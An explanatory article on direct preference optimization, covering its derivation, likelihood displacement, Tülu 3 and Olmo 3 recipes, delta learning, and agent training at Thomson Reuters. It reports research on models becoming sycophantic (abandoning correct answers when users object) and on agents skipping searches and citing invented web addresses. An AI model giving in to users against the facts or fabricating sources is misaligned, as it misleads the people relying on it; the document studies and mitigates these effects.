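# Where direct preference optimization is still used after the turn to reasoning models

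## How DPO works and where it stood when reasoning training arrived

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for the reinforcement learning that turned raw language models into assistants. By 2024 it was a main stage in the training of many openly released models, including Meta's Llama 3.

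In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and large-scale reinforcement learning became central to the field. DPO stayed in use for narrower jobs. Whether it became just a light finishing step at the end of training depends on what it does to a model, what resources it requires and which other stages surround it.

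### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches a language model to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns the model into a usable assistant or reasoner. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

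Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires people to write good examples, and it is often easier to collect judgments about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. Contractors first wrote demonstrations, which gave the team about 13,000 prompts for SFT. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. This second network reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that people would prefer. In the third step, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model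 to get higher scores. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

The third step was hard to reproduce. PPO keeps several large networks in memory and generates new text throughout the run, and small changes in its settings can make training unstable. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to build an open version of the pipeline, and that most "aligned" models of the time had only gone through SFT.

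### Deriving the loss

DPO gets rid of the separate reward model and the text generation by solving the RLHF problem on paper first. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. RLHF looks for the model that maximizes

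$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

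This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. This solution is optimal because algebra turns the objective into the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution on the right, plus a constant, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. However, $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every answer the model could give.

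Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around and solved it for the reward. Let $\Delta(y)$ stand for the log-ratio of an answer: its log-probability under the model minus its log-probability under the reference. For the optimal model, the reward is then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

A model and its reference therefore define a reward, called the implicit reward. It is high for answers that the model is more likely to give than the reference is.

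What remains is to connect this reward to the data. A preference pair consists of one prompt with a chosen (better) answer $y_c$ and a rejected (worse) answer $y_r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, puts the probability that people prefer $y_c$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference of the two rewards enters. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the term nobody could compute cancels. Fitting the model to the observed preferences by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

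$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)\big]\Big),$$

averaged over all pairs. Each pair requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two answers under the model in training and under the reference. The reference never changes, so a developer can compute its two numbers once and store them, a trick that halves peak memory according to Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

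The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model, shows what the loss does:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big],$$

with $\hat r$ for the implicit reward without the $Z$ term. The bracket pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks towards 0 as the ranking becomes securely right, so training effort goes to the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight can make the model's output degenerate.

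A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference because the loss multiplies the difference between the two log-ratios by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios have to move 7 units apart to reach a margin of 0.7 inside the $\sigma$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 1.4 is enough, so the pair's gradient weight shrinks sooner. Online reinforcement learning can measure drift on fresh samples and adjust the penalty during the run, whereas in DPO, as Lambert points out, the dataset and $\beta$ determine the target before training starts.

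DPO did well in its first experiments, where the largest models had 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, its output beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. It was still unclear whether the method would still work well on models many times larger.

### One pair, worked through

In an example with $\beta = 0.1$ and a single pair, the reference model assigns the chosen answer a log-probability of −122 and the rejected one −135. These numbers are large and negative because they are natural logarithms summed over all the tokens of an answer. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

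Suppose that after some training the chosen answer stands at −120 and the rejected one at −140. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 5:

$$0.1 \times \big[(-120 + 122) - (-140 + 135)\big] = 0.1 \times (2 + 5) = 0.7.$$

The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.7)$, about 0.40. The weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.33, so this pair now has about two thirds of its original influence on the update. The reference model already gave the chosen answer the higher probability, but that didn't affect the calculation because DPO measures only change from the reference.

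Suppose the same run instead lowers the chosen answer to −125 and the rejected one to −145. The chosen answer has lost 3 and the rejected one 10, so the difference is again 7 and the loss is again 0.40.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −122 | −135 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen answer rises | −120 | −140 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Chosen answer falls | −125 | −145 | 0.7 | 0.40 |

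The loss is the same to the last decimal in the middle and last rows, even though the model has become about seven times more likely to give the better answer in the middle row and twenty times less likely in the last.

### When the better answer becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the training loss improves. Several groups had already noticed the effect in ordinary DPO runs. Probabilities sum to one, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, some other answer must become more likely, and how much the displacement matters depends on which answer that is.

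Razin and colleagues call the shift in probability benign when the answers that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. To isolate the shift, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When "Yes" was the chosen answer and "No" the rejected one, the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but the probability moved to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". When "No" was chosen over "Never", the probability of "No" in the small model OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

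They attribute this to how the model represents answers as vectors. Answers with similar meanings have similar vectors, so lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers the probability of "No". The more similar the vectors of the two answers in a pair are, the stronger this effect is. The difference between the two vectors can also point towards an unrelated answer, or even an opposite one.

One-token answers are an extreme case, and a long answer can lose probability to its own paraphrases without anyone noticing. But the effect also appeared in a realistic setting, when Razin and colleagues used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Dropping the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the damage. This worked better than the usual remedy, which Meta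 used for Llama 3, of adding an SFT term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen answer. Lambert writes that the exact impact of displacement in practice is not well known.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

In its original form, DPO is an offline method, meaning the developer collects all the answers beforehand and the model generates no text during training. Training therefore takes little compute and is stable, and the pairs can come from any source, including other models. But the pairs may consist of answers the model would never have given, while its own typical mistakes go uncorrected. Many developers therefore mix in on-policy data, which consists of answers from the model they are training.

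Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared offline training, online training and settings between the two. They trained one copy of the model and used a second to generate answers, updating the second with the first's latest weights every $s$ training steps. With $s = 1$, every batch comes from the current model, and training is online. If the second copy is never updated, training is offline. Anything between is semi-online, and they tried values of 5, 10 and 100. They used the DPO loss at every setting, which shows that it doesn't require old data, although offline runs performed worse than the others in their tests.

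Among online methods, DPO competes most often with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and GRPO weights each answer in training by its reward minus the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO doesn't need a value model, the additional network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward.

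The rewards can come from a reward model or from a program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program that checks whether the answer is right. Lambert's *Lecture 5*, from the same course, gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20, where the reward is 1 if the extracted answer is 77. For code, the program runs tests. These checks take little compute and are much harder to game than a learned score, which is a large part of why reinforcement learning worked so well for reasoning. But a program of this kind can't check whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is tactful, so developers still need preferences in some form for those.

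### Recipes from 2022 to 2026

InstructGPT set the pattern of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then training a reward model, then optimizing against it with PPO. DPO was published in May 2023 but took some months to catch on, because people first had to find suitable data and settings, such as surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 then showed that it worked, and many more open models trained with DPO followed.

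Meta ran the largest public test of DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), post-training took six rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on human comparisons, had the current best model write typically 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest (rejection sampling). It then ran SFT on the results and finished with DPO on the newest preference pairs. Meta also tried PPO, and found that DPO needed less compute at this scale and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Meta still used a reward model, but only to filter answers. Because each round drew its preference pairs from the best models of the previous round, the procedure was already not purely offline.

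Later in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI published a three-stage training recipe in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024): supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The paper coined the term RLVR and used the method last, to further improve mathematics and precise instruction following.

Two months later, the order of importance flipped. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and goes straight to reinforcement learning. The developers then sampled answers from the resulting model, selected the best, and ran SFT again on these and non-reasoning data, about 800,000 samples in total according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. A second stage of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The pipeline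 doesn't use DPO, even for training on human preferences, which Llama 3 did with DPO and DeepSeek-R1 did with reinforcement learning.

By 2026 the recipes had changed again. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a pattern, beginning with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, in which developers train separate specialists for mathematics, code and other domains, then distil them all into one general model. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten specialists. Other laboratories, such as the makers of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, stayed with stages of reinforcement learning. DPO does not appear in any of the survey's outlines for these 2026 models, but the survey also includes Olmo 3, from late 2025, which kept DPO between SFT and RLVR.

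### Three tests for a finishing step

"Finishing step" bundles together three claims that can come apart:

1. The stage comes last.
2. It is cheap relative to the rest of post-training.
3. It changes the manner of a model's answers more than what the model can do.

Tülu 3 is a good model to apply these tests to because Lambert and colleagues published scores after every training stage. It fails the first test outright because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) came after DPO.

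DPO took less compute than RLVR. For the model with 8 billion parameters, DPO ran for 10 hours on 8 GPUs (80 GPU-hours), and RLVR ran for 65 hours on the same number (520 GPU-hours). For the 70-billion model, DPO took about 1,200 GPU-hours and RLVR about 2,900. The team kept checkpoints from before the end of the RLVR runs, so the useful part of those runs took somewhat less. These figures cover only training, not preparing the data. The smaller model's DPO stage used some 271,000 preference pairs, most of which required sampling answers from several models and paying for GPT-4o to rate them, so DPO's advantage is smaller for anyone who has to build such a collection from scratch.

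The third test is the hard one. These are the scores after each stage for the smallest and the largest model:

| Benchmark | 8B: SFT | DPO | RLVR | 405B: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
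| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

At both sizes, DPO's biggest gain is on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers, which fits the idea that DPO changes a model's manner. But DPO also raised the small model's score on competition mathematics by 10.5 points, and RLVR then added only 1.7. The large model lost 3.5 points on the same benchmark after DPO, and RLVR more than recovered the loss. One plausible reason for the difference is that the small model had more to learn from preference pairs in which stronger models had written many of the answers.

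Benchmark scores also mix two things that the test is meant to separate, what a model knows and how it answers. Lambert and colleagues note that many of the lowest scores in their comparisons come from models that failed to follow the required format or repeated themselves. If DPO corrects such a habit, a model's mathematics score rises even though it knows no more mathematics.

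## DPO between imitation and reinforcement learning

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested, by removing the stronger models, whether DPO had worked in the Tülu 3 recipe because such models wrote many of the chosen answers. The Allen Institute for AI then built the DPO stage of its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, on the results. That stage comes between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning and is meant to make the model more capable.

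### Learning from the gap between two answers

According to the delta learning hypothesis, a model can improve by training on preference pairs even when the preferred answer is no better than what the model already writes, as long as it is better than the rejected answer in some useful respect. SFT on the same preferred answers would do nothing or make the model worse.

Geng and colleagues first tried this on a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training, and they trained it on answers with only two or three.

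| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings brought the model's heading count down towards three. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised the count far beyond anything in the data, until the model turned nearly every word into a heading. In the DPO gradient, whatever the two answers share largely cancels, which leaves a push towards more headings and nothing to make the model stop at three.

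The effect on general ability was at first much smaller than the effect on headings, which are a matter of style. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs from older, weaker models raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 56.1. In another test, the chosen answers came from the model itself and the rejected ones from a related 3-billion-parameter model. DPO then raised the score by 0.4 points, and reversing the pairs lowered it by 0.7.

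The gains were larger for a model that had only gone through SFT. Geng and colleagues took the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B and kept the original prompts but replaced all the answers. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones. The larger model's answer always counted as better, without a judge comparing the two, though GPT-4o would have agreed on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, for which the GPT-4o ratings alone had cost about $10,000, raised it to 63.0.

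The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 57.5, about the same as the student, but scored much higher on the MATH benchmark, with 63.1 to the student's 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 may therefore come partly from ordinary learning from a better model. School mathematics (GSM8K) is a clearer case, with an even weaker pair of models. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 and the student 76.0. After DPO on pairs that preferred the 1.5B model's answers to those of a 0.5B model, the student scored 79.8.

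Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap has to be by building 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, and having GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better chosen answers also helped, but only up to roughly the student's level.

Two datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The log-probabilities of both answers fell during training, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both answers are far better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

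### Why two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. The student has a weight vector $\theta$ and answers "yes" to an input $x$ with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$. The correct answer is "yes" whenever $\theta^{*} \cdot x \ge 0$, for some unknown vector $\theta^{*}$ of length one. Two teachers with vectors $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ label every input 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Training makes the better teacher's label $y_c$ more likely and the worse teacher's label $y_r$ less likely.

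The gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ is $(y - \sigma(\theta \cdot x))\,x$. Subtracting one teacher's gradient from the other's removes the student's own prediction and leaves

$$(y_c - y_r)\,x.$$

Only inputs on which the teachers disagree have any effect. Averaged over normally distributed inputs, this step is proportional to

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

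Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between each teacher and $\theta^{*}$, where 1 means a perfect classifier. The overlap of $v$ with $\theta^{*}$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, even if both teachers are bad.

For example, a student whose cosine with the truth is 0.9 gets about 14% of answers wrong, while teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 get 33% and 40% wrong. Imitating either teacher would make the student worse, but the difference between the two teachers has an overlap of 0.2 with the truth.

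The step also contains the teachers' own errors. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0,$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine and $s$ measures how far the errors in $v$ line up with the errors the student already makes. In the example, the first term is $0.2 \times 0.19 = 0.038$. With many dimensions, $s$ is usually close to zero because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Training must still stop in time. If it went on forever, the student would end up pointing along $v$, errors included, and would lose what it knew at the start.

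The proof assumes a linear classifier and a simplified loss with no reference model, so it shows how such learning is possible but does not guarantee it for real language models. Still, the need to stop training early also appeared in practice.

### How Olmo 3 Think uses the pairs

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the Olmo 3 models, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters. The team also published the data and intermediate checkpoints. The Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, first go through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning written mostly by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. After that, further imitation no longer helped, and the team turned to delta learning.

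The DPO data starts with 200,000 prompts on mathematics, code, science, chat and other subjects. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B generates the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, both with reasoning switched on. The older method, in which a judge picks from many models' answers, was less suitable because few open models showed their reasoning.

The team then filtered only the chosen answers, for example removing those in which the model identified itself as another company's product. It left the rejected answers unfiltered, since mistakes in them may make the contrast more useful. The team also removed prompts that overlapped with the benchmarks.

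Every experiment with long reasoning takes a lot of compute. Ettinger and colleagues therefore compared mixtures of prompts using short answers without reasoning, and generated reasoning answers only for the three best mixtures. They trained for one epoch, so the model saw each pair once. They tried several learning rates and dataset sizes, treating a smaller dataset as a form of early stopping. In tests for Olmo 3 Instruct, the related model that answers without reasoning, scores on chat and logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics contest were still rising.

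Unlike in the experiments with weak teachers, the chosen answers here came from Qwen3 32B, a model well above the student. On ten benchmarks, Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2, the 7-billion-parameter development model that the team used as the student averaged 70.3, and Qwen3 0.6B averaged 35.1. The very wide gap between the two Qwen models and the finding that imitation no longer worked both carried over from delta learning.

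### What DPO added before reinforcement learning

The first ablation compared SFT on the chosen answers with DPO on the full pairs of chosen and rejected answers, each starting from a copy of the development model. An ablation is an experiment that changes one part of a recipe to see what that part contributes.

| Benchmark | Start | More SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
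| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

SFT lowered every score. DPO raised scores in mathematics, programming and logic, left knowledge almost unchanged, and made the model worse at following precise instructions, so its effects went well beyond style.

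The reason SFT did so much damage is less clear. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the chosen answers were weaker than the data the model had already imitated. Yet Qwen3 32B beats the development model on all ten benchmarks, so low quality isn't an obvious explanation. More SFT on a smaller, different dataset might also have pulled the model away from its earlier training, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

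In the second ablation, which also used 7-billion-parameter models, the team ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starting from both the SFT model and the DPO model.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
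| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Average of all ten | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 with it, so most of its benefit remained after RLVR. DPO helped more with programming, while RLVR helped more with following precise instructions, where it made up for the loss from DPO.

These are single runs of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues measured how much each benchmark's score varies when they repeat an evaluation. If those errors are independent, the ten-benchmark average should vary by only about 0.2 points, well below the 2.2-point advantage. That estimate leaves out any variation between training runs, which can't be measured with only one run per setting.

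The advantage of starting from DPO might also shrink with more reinforcement learning. On a mathematics benchmark that RLVR targeted directly, the runs from SFT and from DPO ended at about the same level. The team later extended reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps, which raised its AIME 2025 score from 72.5 to 78.1. Performance was still improving when the team stopped for lack of compute. DPO had added 4.5 points on that benchmark, compared with only 1.8 from the first 750 steps. It is not known how a 2,300-step run without DPO would have performed.

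Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, provides further evidence. Suppose two models each have a pass@1 of 50%. If the first always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@32 is also 50%. If the second solves every problem half the time, its pass@32 is almost 100%. The second is a much better starting point for RLVR, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that are all wrong.

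Ettinger and colleagues found that the DPO model had a higher pass@k than the SFT model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, up to $k = 32$, even though its token choices had become less varied. They conclude that DPO expanded what the model can solve, rather than only making existing solutions more frequent.

This partly answers the objection that a higher score might just reflect tidier formatting, because a formatting flaw that spoils some answers lowers pass@1 but would rarely spoil all 32 attempts at a problem. Still, two years of AIME contain only 60 problems, and the SFT model might find the missing solutions with more than 32 attempts. The evidence supports a real gain in capability within a practical number of samples, which is also what matters for reinforcement learning.

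### A side effect that no single pair explains

Two models differ in many ways besides reasoning quality, and DPO can transfer those differences too. One is the tendency to abandon a correct answer because the user objects, which Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*.

They worked with Olmo 3 7B Instruct, not Think. Its DPO data contains 125,000 pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B with reasoning switched off, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The Olmo team needed a wide gap in the judged pairs as well. When it first added better models to the pool, the average score was no higher than with the older data, so it had to bring weak models back and always use the worst answer as the rejected one.

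In the sycophancy test, the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and the user then pushes back with one of 11 messages, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it admit a mistake. Blank and colleagues used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in their study could answer. The SFT model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases and the DPO model in 32%. The next stage, reinforcement learning, did not lower the rate, which was 33% afterwards.

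Obvious bad examples in the data can't account for this. The team found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and in none of them did the model give in to the user. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so on their face the pairs favor disagreeing with users who are wrong.

The explanation of Blank and colleagues starts from the implicit reward. Suppose that model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one. Someone who sees two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ and knows both models can work out the probability that C wrote the first and R the second:

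$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward $\ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. The best-fitting reward is therefore high for anything C is more likely to write than R, whether or not it improves the answer. The formula strictly covers only the kinds of prompts in the training data. We would need an experiment to find out whether the effect spreads to arguments with a user.

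Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on the same prompts with different pairs of teachers. They compared each student's sycophancy rate with the natural logarithm of the chosen teacher's rate divided by the rejected teacher's. This log-ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$). Five of the pairs show the pattern, with the SFT starting point at 12.5%:

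| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The student that learned from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B became almost three times as sycophantic as its chosen teacher, much as the model trained on three headings went on to write 81. OLMo 2 7B is the most sycophantic teacher in the table, but it had far less effect because its rejected partner was often sycophantic too. OLMo 2 7B was also the smaller model in its pair, and preferring its answers still raised the student's rate of sycophancy. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that students become sycophantic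 whenever they learn from the larger model.

Reversing the original Qwen pairs cut sycophancy to 0.6%, but it isn't a usable remedy because the student's measured accuracy on MMLU fell from 56% to 39%. The drop was partly due to the wordy style the student had learned, which often made it reach the length limit before giving an answer.

Blank and colleagues also tried six other losses that contrast good and bad answers, and all of them produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Two of the students trained with these losses often gave no readable answer in the second turn, so their exact rates are less certain. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the sycophancy rate to only 21%. The contrast that makes delta learning effective therefore also seems to cause most of the increase in sycophancy.

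Filtering out individual examples barely reduced sycophancy. The team compared the internal activations of the SFT and DPO models to find the direction in which training had changed the model, then removed up to 60,000 pairs that aligned most strongly with that direction. In a separate test, 75,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models reproduced the full effect, while 10,000 raised the sycophancy rate by only about two points. The signal appears to be weak in each pair and spread across nearly all of them.

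Changing the teachers worked better. A student trained only on the GPT-judged half of the data had a sycophancy rate of 21%, compared with 38% for the Qwen half. In a large pool, many models supply both chosen and rejected answers, so the average sycophancy rates of the two groups are closer and the log-ratio is smaller. It doesn't vanish, because stronger models win more often and also tend to be more sycophantic. Results from Tülu 3 are consistent with this account, since its original DPO data came from a judged pool and sycophancy fell from 11% to 7% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept its prompts but used the two Qwen models as teachers, the rate rose to 27%. A judge may therefore still be worth using to limit sycophancy, even though delta learning made it unnecessary for benchmark scores.

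The measurements cover one kind of conversation and student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results also depend on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong option, Olmo's SFT model already switched about 97% of the time, and DPO didn't raise that rate. Olmo 3 Think learned from the same two Qwen models, but with their reasoning turned on, and these results don't establish that it learned the same behavior.

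### Thomson and the decisions inside a research run

More recently, DPO has served as a middle stage in training agents, which work through a task over many steps with tools such as search. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters adapted open Qwen models for legal, tax and news work. The company first pretrained the models further on specialist documents, then trained them with two stages of DPO followed by two of reinforcement learning.

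The team skipped a separate SFT stage because in its tests SFT quickly damaged general abilities, even with general examples mixed in. Instead, it added an SFT term to the DPO loss and weighted it by task. The weight is high for tasks with one correct answer or format, and low or zero where the preference concerns something like style. The SFT term also counters likelihood displacement. The loss averages log-ratios over an answer's tokens instead of summing them, to reduce the influence of length.

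For the larger model, the first DPO stage ran for 382 steps on a broad collection of tasks. Chen and colleagues looked for a data mixture that would keep any area from falling far behind, since reinforcement learning builds on abilities the model already has. The mixture that worked best on a small test model did worse than a hand-picked one on the large model, so they had to finish the search at full size. As with Olmo 3 Think, the gains went beyond presentation. Relative to its starting point, the model improved by 5% in general reasoning and 9% in multilingual tasks, but lost about 3% in both coding and writing.

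The second stage took only 67 steps and focused on research runs, in which an agent plans an investigation, searches for documents, summarizes them and writes a report with citations. A run contains dozens of decisions, and a single score at the end does little to identify which were wrong. The team therefore recorded complete runs and cut them at important decisions. It gave several models the same history up to each cut, had each model produce the next step, and paired a better step with a worse one.

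How the team decided which step was better depended on the decision:

- For planning and research steps, it preferred a model that did better on research tasks overall to a weaker one.
- For summaries and reports, a judge model checked the claims against the retrieved documents, and the team dropped pairs with nearly equal scores.
- For tool use, a simple program preferred a step that called a search tool to one that answered without searching.

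The last rule addressed reports written from memory. Every model the team tested sometimes skipped the search and produced a finished-looking report, typically with about seven invented web addresses. For a question about Nordic policy on the Arctic Council, for example, the rejected step answered at once and cited made-up news links, while the chosen step issued three searches. The preference applies only to the choice between searching and answering, before the model has written any report.

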